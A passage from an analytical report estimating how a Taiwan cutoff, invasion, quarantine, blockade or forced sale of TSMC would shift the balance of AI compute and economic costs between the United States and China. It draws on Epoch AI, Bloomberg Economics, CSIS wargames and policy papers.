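| 2029 | 176 million | Early 2034 | Mid-2037 |

If Chinese output doubles every year, the United States keeps its lead for about five years after the cutoff, whenever the cutoff happens, because the US stock and Chinese output are growing at nearly the same rate. If Chinese output grows by 50% a year, each year the cutoff is delayed pushes back the date China catches up by two years. The United States would also have more domestic fabs operating by 2029, which the table doesn't include.

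The later dates in the doubling column are hard to believe. For them to hold, China would have to make 77 million H100e in 2033, more than four times the top of Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030. The figures for American stocks of compute could also be too high. Epoch sees some evidence that growth in new computing capacity is slowing further, although the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

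A cutoff might also be temporary. Bloomberg Economics models a blockade that lasts a year, mainly to make its scenarios comparable, but thinks that in reality someone would break it or Beijing would lift it much sooner. If Taiwan's fabs survived but had been idle, exports might take months to restart.

If shipments stopped for all of 2027, took six months to recover, and then stayed at the 2026 rate, the United States would receive about 22 million H100e a year from the middle of 2028. By the end of 2031 it would have about 112 million, compared with 42 million for China if China doubled its output every year. A temporary blockade would delay American developers by a year or two, and China would be unlikely to catch up in that time, so the long-run danger to the American lead is the permanent loss of the factories.

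### A gloomier model

Few people have published a calculation like this. The amateur model mentioned earlier, which adds an invasion to the AI 2027 scenario, gives China a much faster route. It follows two fictional companies from that scenario, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. DeepCent starts in May 2025 with about a ninth of OpenBrain's compute.

In the model, an invasion cuts the supply of new American compute by a factor of 12 to 18. Each government can respond by giving its leading company the compute of its domestic rivals, which multiplies that company's compute by 2.5. The model compares the two companies by the total operations each has performed, rather than by its installed chips. If the invasion comes in November 2026 and both governments do this, these totals are about equal two years later.

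The model reaches this result so quickly mainly because DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold each year. At that rate, China's 5 million H100e would pass 36 million in about 15 months. But China would have to add 20 million H100e in its first year without Taiwan, while the estimates above suggest it could add only 0.6 to 1.5 million. At the same growth rates, DeepCent would catch up with its US rival in January 2031 even without a war, whereas Epoch expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia through 2028.

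In a version of the model where extra compute brings diminishing returns, the American company stays ahead unless China steals one of its AI models.

The growth rates come from AI 2027, a scenario in which Taiwan's factories keep running. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, attributes America's lead in the scenario mainly to compute. It places TSMC in the American sphere of influence because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. An invasion would change that situation completely, so neither company's growth rate can be applied to one without adjustment.

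### Broken chips and damaged data centres

Chips fail, and after a cutoff replacements would be scarce. Suppose 10% of each country's chips fail for good every year, a rate chosen only for illustration. Then:

next year's total = this year's total × (1 − 0.10) + new chips

With no new supply, the American stock would fall from 36 million H100e to 21 million in five years. It would lose 3.6 million in the first year, more than the high estimate of what the United States and its allies could make that year. China would also lose chips, but fewer, because its stock would be smaller. If China's output doubled every year, these losses would let it catch up with the United States in a little over four years instead of nearly five.

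Operators could probably keep permanent losses below 10% for a while. Many faults are in cables, power supplies or other replaceable parts, and operators could strip broken servers for spares. They could also run the chips more gently. China would find it harder to keep its Nvidia chips running, since smuggled hardware comes without manufacturer support.

Attacks are harder to model. American compute is concentrated in ever larger sites, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100e at Colossus 2 this year. Losing a site of that size would reduce the US stock by 4%, which is slightly more compute than China could make in the first year after a cutoff. China would need many successful attacks on that scale to erase the American lead, and the United States would presumably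 retaliate. If both countries lost the same share of their chips, the ratio of their compute would not change.

If attacks also reached chip fabs, the United States could lose those in Arizona and still have more compute than China for nearly five years, even if Chinese output doubled every year. If China lost SMIC's best fabs, it could not catch up.

### The cost to each economy

The estimates below are for whole economies, in the first year.

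| Estimate | Scenario | United States | China | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the US and China | −6.6% | −11% | −9.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Year-long blockade | −3.2% | −8.9% | −5.3% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Higher tension, no major crisis | −0.2% | −0.6% | −0.2% |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2022 | Loss of Taiwan's chips | −11% | Not given | Not given |

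Bloomberg adds up the damage from missing chips, lost trade and falling financial markets. For each industry, it counts only the larger of the losses from the chip shortage and from lost trade, to avoid counting the same lost output twice. In the war scenario, all trade between the United States and China stops, and the world loses about $10.6 trillion. If every industry that uses chips shut down completely, the global loss would exceed 15%.

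Jacobs reports the 11% figure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body. It is much larger than Bloomberg's estimate for a full war. The association's members had a clear interest in a frightening number in 2022, when Congress approved $52 billion in subsidies for American chipmaking. The figure could still be right, but Bloomberg's estimate is easier to check because Bloomberg explains its method.

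Bloomberg's figure may be too low for the United States today because it relies on trade data from 2022, before the AI boom. In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics used 2018 trade data to put the cost of a war at about $10 trillion. Its estimate has changed little since then, while spending on AI has soared. Bloomberg warns that a crash in AI shares and a slump in investment could add to the American loss.

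The price of the remaining chips would rise sharply. A 2023 working paper from the US International Trade Commission, cited by the think tank ITIF (2025), estimated that a major disruption to trade in Taiwanese semiconductors would raise the price of logic chips in the United States by 59%. The price of AI accelerators would probably rise more, because their production depends so heavily on TSMC. AI companies could outbid many other buyers, but even at high prices, manufacturers couldn't build new packaging lines in a few weeks.

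Other work also suggests that China's economy is more vulnerable than America's. In *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. Epoch traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, and models both a Taiwan shock and a separation of the US and Chinese economies. In Bloomberg's blockade scenario, China loses 2.8 times as large a share of its GDP as the United States does.

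China is so exposed because its factories put chips into so many of the world's phones, computers, cars and machines. But Epoch's figure covers the whole economy and doesn't measure who would lose more AI compute. The United States gets almost all of its new compute from Taiwan. China would lose its foreign chips and memory, but it might still make 1.2 million H100e in the first year, about what its designers are producing now. China could therefore lose much less of its supply of new AI chips than the United States, even if its economy suffered far more.

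### Who would pay for AI

The economic shock would hit American AI companies while they were spending almost all the cash their businesses brought in. Epoch AI estimated in May that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

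The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* argues that a serious disruption in Taiwan would halt AI investment. It quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in January that a blockade or the destruction of Taiwan's chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse".

The boom would certainly stop, partly because there would be few chips left to buy. The large cloud companies would save the money they had planned to spend on chips, and they might earn more from their existing servers. Tight supply has already raised chip rental prices by about 30% this year, and a cutoff would make compute much scarcer unless a depression destroyed demand for it.

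Developers that rent their compute would be in more danger. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. It would face higher rents just as its investors were losing money elsewhere. If it failed, the chips it rents would still be in American data centres, where another company could use them. Bankruptcies would change who controlled American compute without reducing the national total much. A shortage of money would matter more a few years later, when the United States needed to finance new fabs and packaging plants.

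The Chinese government would also have trouble paying for the huge expansion of chip and memory production it would need while its economy shrank by about a tenth. AI and other technology goods made up 33% of China's exports by August, according to *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026). The column argues that a slump in AI spending would do limited harm to China's GDP, because China would also import fewer of the components for those goods. A war would cost China far more than a slump. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they have little AI income to spend on chips, let alone factories.

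## Whether China could seize TSMC's factories and run them

If China captured TSMC's factories and kept them running, it could overtake the United States in compute in little more than a year. At TSMC's 2026 rate of nearly 30 million H100e a year, China's stock would grow from 5 million to America's 36 million in that time. With only its own factories, China would need about five years, even if it doubled its output every year.

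Few analysts expect TSMC's fabs to run anywhere near full capacity if China seized them, because they need foreign supplies that China would probably lose. But China could still gain a lot if the fabs ran poorly, and something even if they didn't run at all.

### What a captured fab would need

Pham and Scholten argue that seizing TSMC's factories would not give China chips the way seizing Indonesia's oil fields gave Japan oil in the Second World War, because no country can make chips alone. They accept that China would have good reason to invade if TSMC could make leading-edge chips using only Taiwanese supplies.

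The table lists TSMC's main needs. The last column is a rough judgement and assumes that the fab survives the fighting undamaged.

| Need | Who could withhold it | Could China replace it? | When production would suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and technicians | The staff themselves | Partly, with engineers from SMIC | Within days |
| Steady power | Fuel exporters, or a navy that stopped their ships | Yes, after repairing the grid | At once, until repairs |
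| Chemicals and gases | Mainly Japan | Partly, and more easily for older processes | Weeks to months, as stocks ran out |
| Spare parts and servicing | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Mostly by stripping other machines | Months |
| HBM for AI chips | South Korea | Partly, from CXMT | When stocks in Taiwan ran out |
| Design software and customers' designs | The United States and Britain | Partly, with Chinese designs | A year or more, since a fab can keep printing existing designs |

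Published estimates of how long a captured fab could keep running are vague. Taiwan's economics ministry has said that supply cuts and unstable power would paralyse the fabs within a short time, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News. *Annexation of Taiwan* (Collins and Erickson, 2024) quotes Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factory "not operable". Both the ministry and Liu had an interest in deterring Beijing.

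Yadav and Reason, in an assessment for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say that lithography machines might not work effectively for even a day without someone managing them. This suggests that China would need TSMC's staff, but it doesn't show how long a fab with willing staff could run on its existing supplies.

Power would be less of a problem after a conquest than during a blockade, because China could send fuel to the island once it controlled the ports. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reports that Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, warned that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the global economy, and that Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the concern.

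China would also lose American equipment from companies such as KLA. Tom's Hardware thinks that without it, even the existing processes would be interrupted.

Yadav and Reason doubt that countries would sanction China for long. China's economy is far stronger than Russia's, and even Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand stayed out of the sanctions on Russia. These are good reasons to doubt that a general trade boycott would last, but withholding chipmaking supplies would be easier. Only a few governments would have to agree, and they already restrict what their companies can sell to Chinese chipmakers.

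### Threatening to destroy the fabs

The best-known proposal for denying China the fabs is to threaten to blow them up. In *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, McKinney and Harris (2021) start from the view that China could probably conquer Taiwan even if America intervened. A Chinese analyst told them that China's military aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 to respond. They argue that if Taiwan can't stop an invasion, it should make sure China would regret invading.

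Destroying TSMC's plants would cut off China's most important chip supplier during a war. To make the threat believable, McKinney and Harris suggest a mechanism that would destroy the plants automatically once Taiwan confirmed an invasion. They also propose sanctions, missile strikes on Chinese fabs, and refuge abroad for Taiwan's engineers. To reward restraint, they would have Washington restate that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence.

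McKinney and Harris cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its iron ore mines if Nazi Germany invaded. But Sweden also kept selling ore to Germany, so Germany had a supply to lose. China also had a supply to lose when McKinney and Harris wrote in 2021. American export controls have since removed most of it, so the threat to destroy TSMC's factories is now a much weaker deterrent.

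Some Americans have suggested that the United States should destroy TSMC's factories itself. In 2023 Congressman Seth Moulton mentioned the idea of telling China that the United States would "blow up" TSMC in response to an invasion. Michele Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, replied that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year, Taiwan News reported. Moulton had offered the idea as an example and said it was not necessarily the best strategy, according to the Liberty Times, but many reports left that out.

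Chiu Kuo-cheng, then Taiwan's defence minister, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities. Hioe (2023) points out that an American strike on TSMC would be an act of war against Taiwan. To destroy the factories, the United States would therefore have to attack Taiwan while trying to help it, or wait until Taiwan had lost.

Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, had already called such plans unnecessary in 2022. According to Taiwan News, he told legislators that even if China owned TSMC, production would stop once ASML and other suppliers cut the company off, whatever condition the plants were in.

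### Whether the threat would work

Beijing would have good reason to doubt that Taiwan would carry out the threat, because Taiwan's leaders would have to wreck their most valuable company while still hoping to win the war. McKinney and Harris admit that convincing China would be a major challenge.

An automatic mechanism would remove the temptation to wait, but someone would have to decide what sets it off. If only a full invasion triggered it, Beijing could impose a quarantine or seize a small island without setting it off. If lesser attacks also triggered it, Taiwan might destroy its own industry in a crisis that could have ended peacefully.

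Yadav and Reason also worry that destroying the fabs could damage Taiwanese morale and let China claim it had tried to save the industry while "separatists" ruined it. The United States would also have one less reason to launch a counter-offensive. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan's military needs advanced chips for its missiles, though this would matter less in a short war, which Taiwan would fight mostly with missiles it already had.

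Even a believable threat might not deter a government whose aims are political. A response to *Broken Nest* on the website of China's Taiwan Affairs Office said reunification was "definitely not for TSMC". Yadav and Reason think destroying the fabs would do little or nothing to stop an invasion.

McKinney and Harris have a partial answer. They assume that, besides Taiwan, Beijing wants economic growth and stability at home, and that an economic crisis would threaten both. Their argument doesn't require Beijing to want Taiwan for the chips, because a government with political reasons for a war can still decide that the damage would be too great.

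But Beijing already has to expect most of that damage, including the loss of Taiwan's chips. If the fabs would stop anyway, a threat to destroy them adds only the prospect of having to rebuild factories that China might otherwise restart one day. That probably wouldn't change a decision about war.

The threat to disable the machines could even backfire. The Tom's Hardware article *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* suggests that China might attack simply to deprive the United States of chips, even if it knew it couldn't use the fabs. In that case, disabling the machines would help China achieve its goal.

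### Disabling the machines and moving the engineers

Switching machines off would be less drastic. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded. ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, which carried the report. The government had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

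The evidence comes from unnamed people, and both companies declined to comment. Bloomberg's sources described only disabling the machines, although the Tom's Hardware headline used the phrase "self-destruct". Disabling them might be reversible. If it is, ASML could restart the machines after a failed invasion, and chip production would recover much sooner than if Taiwan had blown up the fabs. But if China captured the machines, it might also find a way to restart them.

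The remote shut-off covers only extreme ultraviolet machines. It would not stop China from using the older deep ultraviolet machines, which SMIC's engineers already know well.

Yadav and Reason compare four things Taiwan could do:

| Strategy | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Destroy the fabs, or threaten to | Not very credible, and unlikely to stop an invasion |
| Sabotage key equipment | More credible than demolition, as a last resort |
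| Evacuate key staff | Could work, but unlikely |
| Rely on sanctions and international law | Sanctions are likely but hard to sustain, and law won't stop China |

They favour sabotage over demolition because it could deny China the fabs with less permanent damage. The timing would be difficult because Taiwan might lose its chance if it waited, but would harm itself needlessly if it acted early and then won the war. Individual engineers might also act without orders.

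Yadav and Reason say that Taiwan's government appears to prefer sabotage, citing Chen's remark about the golden hen. They seem to have misread Chen, who was arguing that foreign suppliers could stop production without anyone damaging the fabs.

Evacuating all of TSMC's staff, about 73,000 people by Yadav and Reason's count, would be impractical. They suggest moving a smaller group with rare skills to Japan or South Korea. For this to work, Taiwan would have to hold out long enough to get them off the island and choose people whom SMIC's engineers couldn't replace. Even if Taiwan won the war, some might never come back.

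American officials told Bloomberg in 2022 that the United States would consider evacuating TSMC's engineers in the worst case. Chiu replied that none of Taiwan's war games had included such an evacuation, according to the Taipei Times (2022). Chen said that TSMC was "a whole system" and that nobody could simply relocate it.

Chen's point is a good reason to doubt that evacuated engineers could quickly rebuild TSMC in Arizona, but a much weaker reason to doubt that their absence would hurt China. Losing a few essential people can stop a complicated system from working, even if those people couldn't build another one elsewhere.

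An evacuation would probably have to start before the fighting, when it would look like abandoning the island, so Taiwan's government would have strong reasons to put it off until it was too late.

### What China could gain anyway

China would gain compute fastest by seizing finished chips. If a third of the chips shipped in the last quarter of 2026 were still in Taiwan when an invasion began, China could capture nearly 4 million H100e, or about three years of its own output at the rate expected for 2027. The American lead would fall from about 7 to 1 to just under 4 to 1. China could also capture far fewer, because companies would fly out as many chips as they could if they had any warning, and Taiwanese workers could easily ruin the rest.

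China would also gain TSMC's machines. TSMC has about half of all ASML's machines, according to Yadav and Reason, so China could strip some for parts to keep others running. Chinese toolmakers could take apart an extreme ultraviolet machine to see how it works, though that wouldn't teach them to make the mirrors and lasers inside it.

The deep ultraviolet machines might be more useful at first. TSMC's original 7-nanometre process doesn't use extreme ultraviolet light, so China could plausibly keep those lines running or move the machines to its own fabs. China's long-run output after a cutoff depends largely on whether it can equip new factories without foreign suppliers, so captured machines would make the higher estimates of that output more likely to be right.

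The know-how of TSMC's engineers could help China for longer. Collins and Erickson compare them to the more than 1,600 German rocket specialists whom the United States recruited after the Second World War. The US Army estimated that the Germans had advanced its rocket programmes by ten years.

Chipmaking know-how would probably help less than that, because much of it concerns machines that China can't buy. It would mainly help by reducing defects. Suppose 35% of the dies SMIC makes for Huawei's Ascend 950 work. If Taiwanese engineers helped SMIC halve the number of defects per wafer, 59% would work, and SMIC would get about two-thirds more working chips from the same wafers.

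To protect this knowledge, Taiwan tightened its industrial espionage rules in 2022 and now lists 32 core technologies, according to the Taipei Times (2025). But a conquered government couldn't enforce those rules. Taiwan's cabinet also promised in July to keep TSMC's most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). That technology would therefore be there if China invaded.

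China's largest possible gain would come from keeping a small part of TSMC running. With a tenth of the Taiwanese capacity working, it would have more capacity than Arizona's first fab, which could make the logic dies for about 7.5 million H100e a year.

It would then run short of memory. On Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei will have an eleventh as much usable Chinese HBM in 2028 as Nvidia has from its suppliers. With dies as good as Nvidia's, China could therefore make about an eleventh of Nvidia's expected output that year:

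100 million ÷ 11 ≈ 9 million H100e

With SMIC's dies, Huawei would make just under 1 million from the same memory. The figure of 9 million is an upper limit. To reach it, CXMT would have to keep expanding during a war, Chinese memory would have to be fast enough for the better dies, and China would have to keep at least some extreme ultraviolet machines working without ASML. But even a third of the 9 million would greatly increase China's supply, so captured fabs would be useless only if they failed almost completely.

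### A company that still had its suppliers

These limits would apply if China captured TSMC by force. They would matter much less if Beijing gained control through a forced sale or a settlement that left the factories and staff in place.

Other countries would lose little by cutting off supplies to a ruined or idle TSMC. But if TSMC was still filling their orders under Chinese control, a cutoff would also stop their own chips, so the suppliers might keep delivering. Collins and Erickson call such a cutoff "an economic murder-suicide pact" and doubt that America's allies would agree to it, particularly if Washington had failed to keep Taiwan's sea and air routes open.

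China could benefit without taking all the chips. If Beijing reserved a third of TSMC's AI output for Chinese companies, they would get about 10 million H100e a year at the 2026 rate. That is eight times what China could probably make alone in its first year without Taiwan. American companies would still depend on the rest. The arrangement would require South Korea to keep supplying the memory, but South Korea would have its own reasons not to disrupt the trade.

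TSMC's employees could still resist by leaving or doing less. Collins and Erickson think even a little "quiet quitting" could devastate production because the work is so precise. They also expect executives to remember what happened to Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, after he fell out with the Communist Party.

At least some people in Beijing seem to recognise the problem. In August 湖畔看局, a Chinese commentary account on Taiwan, proposed promising TSMC control over its own management and access to the mainland market after unification. The account doesn't set government policy, and TSMC's staff would have little reason to trust such a promise after watching Hong Kong lose its autonomy. But Beijing would only need to persuade enough staff to stay and run the factories.

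## Quarantine, blockade and the terms of a settlement

Beijing could gain a say over who gets TSMC's chips without invading Taiwan. It would have to control what enters and leaves the island, then offer to relax that control in exchange for concessions. In a quarantine, the factories would keep running and Beijing could adjust the pressure from week to week. A blockade would be much harsher, but it would stop the factories within weeks or months.

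### How a quarantine would work

In 2024, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examined two ways China could restrict shipping to Taiwan. In the smaller operation, described in *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, China announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that take effect in 48 hours. Every cargo ship or tanker bound for Taiwan must first file a declaration with Chinese customs. Companies that refuse could be fined and lose access to the Chinese market.

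More than ten Chinese patrol ships then wait off Kaohsiung, the port that handled about 57% of Taiwan's seaborne trade in 2022. They search only one or two ships a week, all Taiwanese-owned. Beijing can claim success if about three-quarters of shipping companies obey. Most of the patrol ships then go home, but enough remain to show that China could start again.

The larger version covers the whole island for more than two weeks. More than three dozen Chinese law enforcement ships stop one or two vessels a day and impound several. Ships with Chinese approval can still enter, but many companies delay their cargoes because they don't know how strictly China will enforce the rules. Taiwan could do little about this at sea, because its coast guard has 10 oceangoing ships and China's has more than 150.

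China would rely more on companies complying out of fear than on its patrol ships. Eyck Freymann (2026), in *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, expects nearly all airlines and shipping companies to comply at once, because insurers would not cover any that resisted. Many airlines, including American ones, complied in 2013 when China told them to follow its rules in a zone over the East China Sea. But those rules placed little burden on airlines. A compulsory stop in China would take hours, burn fuel and give Chinese officials access to the cargo, so more companies might refuse or stop flying to Taiwan altogether.

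China might not need to stop any ships. Philip Zelikow, who helped to popularise the quarantine scenario in 2021, now prefers to talk about "indirect control". In a seminar recorded in the Hoover Institution's *Defending Taiwan* (2026), he pointed out that Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization only as a separate customs territory. In 2020 the United States stopped treating Hong Kong as separate from China for customs purposes. Beijing could announce that it no longer treats Taiwan as separate either, then enforce its own customs rules against whichever companies it chose. It could do this without anyone surrendering and without a single event that marked the start of a crisis.

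### Controlling cargo that travels by air

The CSIS scenarios are about ships, but AI chips are light and valuable enough to fly. Nvidia should produce 5.9 million chips in 2026. If each weighs a kilogram with its protective packaging, the year's output weighs 5,900 tonnes, or about 60 loads for a large cargo plane. Finished servers are much heavier. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the same chips in racks would fill about three planes a day. These figures are rough, but chips or racks could go by air, so patrol ships off Kaohsiung could miss the AI chip trade entirely.

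To control Taiwan's chip exports, China would have to control flights. In Freymann's scenario, Chinese aviation authorities demand cargo lists from planes entering and leaving Taiwan, and nearly all of these planes must stop in Fujian, the Chinese province opposite the island. Customs officers there could hold one American company's chips while releasing a competitor's, which would give each company a reason to lobby Washington for a quick deal. About 600,000 H100e a week are expected to go to the United States in late 2026. A week's delay at that rate would hold up half as much compute as China could make in its first year without Taiwan.

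Beijing would need an excuse to inspect Taiwan's exports, since customs officers normally look for contraband coming in. The Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 1* suggests Beijing could cite alleged arms transfers to justify inspecting shipments in both directions. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, thinks Beijing might also cite a supposed breach of Chinese law on making or exporting chips.

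Enforcement would be harder in the air than at sea because coast guard officers can't board a plane in flight. If an airline ignored the rules, China would have to punish it later or send fighters to turn the plane back, and using fighters would make the operation look much less like law enforcement. The United States could insure cargo planes itself or use military transports, and it would not need many planes to move only 60 loads a year. China would then have to let the chips leave or threaten to shoot down American aircraft.

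But the factories also need imports. Korean memory and AI wafers from Arizona could reach Taiwan on the same American planes, but fuel and bulk chemicals would have to come by sea, where China could delay them under the same customs rules. Delaying these supplies may therefore be Beijing's strongest leverage over Taiwan's AI chips, even though the chips themselves leave by air.

China could also restrict who leaves Taiwan. Freymann suggests that TSMC's process engineers and their families might struggle to get permission to go. This would weaken the Arizona fabs, the main alternative to Taiwan, even if shipments continued.

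### What Washington could do

Freymann sees three immediate choices for an American president, all of them bad:

- **Accept the new rules.** Chips keep arriving, but Taiwan can no longer import weapons freely, and Beijing can tighten its control later.
- **Use force against the quarantine.** The United States would have to fire first at ships that China describes as customs patrols.
- **Disable or destroy the chip factories, perhaps with sanctions as well.** China would lose the prize, but the world would probably fall into a recession that Washington had started.

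Freymann thinks Beijing would design the quarantine to make the first choice tempting. Many specialists doubt that the United States would fight. In the survey CSIS reported in 2024, only 13% of American experts and 9% of Taiwanese experts were "completely confident" that it would intervene militarily against a quarantine, though the others may still have thought intervention likely.

The speed of AI progress gives Washington another reason to accept the rules for a while. At late-2026 rates, the United States would receive about 16 million more H100e in six months, compared with a stock of 36 million. A president who expected AGI soon might keep quiet, collect as many chips as possible and worry about Taiwan's long-term position later. But Beijing could make the same calculation, and if it cared about the AI race, it would have good reason to start holding back chips early. The period in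 which chips flowed freely might therefore be short.

Freymann proposes "avalanche decoupling", in which the United States and its allies would set low tariffs or mild quotas on particular Chinese goods and tighten them on a predictable schedule, giving companies time to move production elsewhere. He would begin now with about 1% of US-China trade, worth $5 billion to $7 billion a year, and threaten to cover much more if Beijing caused a crisis. The idea draws on the events of April 2025, when Trump imposed tariffs of over 100% on Chinese goods and soon reversed them after markets panicked.

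A threat to raise tariffs gradually is more credible than a threat to end trade at once. But the tariffs would take years to do much damage, while American AI developers would feel a chip shortage within months. Beijing could reasonably expect to get its concessions first.

### A blockade and Taiwan's electricity

Washington could not pretend that a blockade had changed little. A blockade would also limit how long Taiwan's factories could keep running because, according to CSIS's *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, the island imports about 97% of its energy.

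Gas would run out first. Freymann puts Taiwan's gas reserves at around two weeks, and gas generates nearly half of its electricity. CSIS calculated that if no ships arrived and Taiwan had made no special preparations, coal would run out in the ninth week, and electricity production would fall to 20% of normal. Oil would run out in the 26th week, and production would fall to 16%.

If Taiwan's electricity supply fell to 20% of normal, all manufacturing would stop, including chipmaking, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025). TSMC uses roughly a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, so keeping it at full power would take about half of the remaining supply when hospitals and water pumps needed all of it. Before supply fell that far, the government could keep the chip factories running by cutting off other users, plausibly for about two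 months if China didn't bomb the grid and the factories' chemicals lasted. If the government shared the cuts evenly, the factories would struggle to operate soon after the gas ran out.

CSIS found that Taiwan could still produce 80% of its normal electricity in the eighth week if it prepared with larger stockpiles and other measures. A Taiwan that relied more on gas and less on coal and nuclear power would be down to 20% by then.

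The factories' output during those two months would be stuck on the island. At the late-2026 rate, it would total about 7 million H100e, more than China's whole stock at the start of 2027. These chips would be valuable in a negotiation because Beijing could release them immediately after a deal. They would also add to what China could capture if the blockade turned into an invasion.

Chip production would not recover as soon as the power came back on. A wafer spends months moving through a fab, and a sudden loss of power can ruin many of the wafers in production. A two-month stoppage could therefore deprive American buyers of considerably more than two months of chips.

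### What the wargames found

CSIS ran 26 wargames to see how a blockade beginning in 2028 might develop. In most games, the organisers fixed how far each side could escalate. China's options ranged from boarding merchant ships to a war that included attacks on American ships and Japan. Taiwan might resist alone, with American help for its convoys, or with American strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the other five games, the teams chose their own level of violence.

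In each game described in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), the organisers first calculated which merchant ships were available to sail for Taiwan, then modelled how many got through and how the delivered cargo affected Taiwan's economy, especially its electricity. Each round covered one week. The players then saw the results and made new decisions, continuing for up to 20 weeks.

In one game, China attacked ships at sea while the United States and Taiwan escorted convoys. Commercial ships would go no further than Japan, so workers there had to move the cargo onto American and Taiwanese ships for the last stretch. Taiwan's electricity fell to a low of 35% of normal in a week when no cargo arrived. By the end of the 20 weeks, electricity and imports had recovered, but more than a hundred merchant ships, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships had been lost. China's losses were comparable.

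A blockade is therefore a poor way for China to get chips without serious losses. Cancian and Heginbotham conclude in *Lights Out?* that it would not be a low-risk or low-cost option for Beijing and could easily grow into a large war. Taiwan could not withstand a blockade alone. If China bombed the power grid, Taiwan might lose electricity even if convoys got through.

The games in which teams could choose freely are the most relevant to a settlement. Some teams escalated to a high level of violence, while others found a way to stop. CSIS recommends working out in advance how Beijing could back down, as long as Taiwan doesn't have to make substantial concessions. It doesn't explain what besides such concessions would persuade Beijing to stop, and looser export controls are one of the few things Washington could offer.

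These games tracked cargo, combat and electricity, but not AI chips, and no published wargame seems to have included them. Including them could greatly change how players negotiate. Players might press for an early settlement if they knew that every week of blockade deprived American developers of 600,000 H100e, but those who expected AGI within a year or two might refuse any deal that sent more chips to China.

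### Possible settlements and what they would do to compute

A settlement would probably combine several concessions, which affect compute differently. The table compares their effects after two years, using hypothetical settlement terms. It assumes that a crisis ends at the start of 2027 with no lasting damage and that the industry keeps making 30 million H100e a year. The United States normally gets 72% of these, and any chips reserved for China come out of the US share. China also makes 3 million H100e of its own over the two years. The last row repeats the earlier estimates for a complete cutoff.

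| Outcome | China's share of the chips | US total | Chinese total | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei makes political concessions, and US export controls stay | None | 79 million | 8 million | 10 to 1 |
| Washington loosens export controls | A fifth | 67 million | 20 million | 3 to 1 |
| China gets a fixed share of TSMC's output | A third | 59 million | 28 million | 2 to 1 |
| A Chinese owner takes control of TSMC | Half | 49 million | 38 million | 1.3 to 1 |
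| No settlement, and a complete cutoff | None | 38 to 51 million | 7 to 10 million | Between 4 to 1 and 8 to 1 |

If the United States gave China a fifth of the chips, it would have far more compute than after a cutoff, but a smaller lead. An American company that wants to train its next model would welcome this deal. An official who cares mainly about staying ahead of China might prefer the cutoff, at least until the economic damage became clear.

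Looser export controls would be the easiest concession to arrange, because the Commerce Department could issue licences as quickly as Beijing lifted its inspections. Washington already treats these controls as negotiable. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the concession also covered chipmaking machines, its effects would last longer than the table shows, because China could use the machines to make more chips every year.

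A fixed share of TSMC's output would give China more certainty than licences, which an American official can delay or revoke. It would also be easy to check, since both governments could count deliveries. But the United States would have to change its rules first.

If Taipei made only political concessions, the compute totals would hardly change at first. Taiwan might accept that it is part of China in return for running its own affairs, as Hong Kong once did. Freymann expects that Beijing would then erode this autonomy and eventually take control of the chip industry. The 10-to-1 lead in the table would last only as long as Beijing chose not to interfere with TSMC.

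### A forced sale of TSMC

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a study for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a scenario in which Beijing uses military pressure to buy TSMC. It begins in May 2027 with live-fire exercises around Taiwan. China requires aircraft bound for Taiwan to land first at Xiamen or Quanzhou. Most air cargo services stop flying and insurers warn ships away, while Xi assures TSMC's customers and suppliers that their shipments are safe.

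By August, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. The heads of SMIC and a Chinese state chip fund call TSMC's chairman and offer to buy 51% of the company. If TSMC and Taipei agree, China will protect all traffic to and from Taiwan. If they refuse, the exercises may go on for months.

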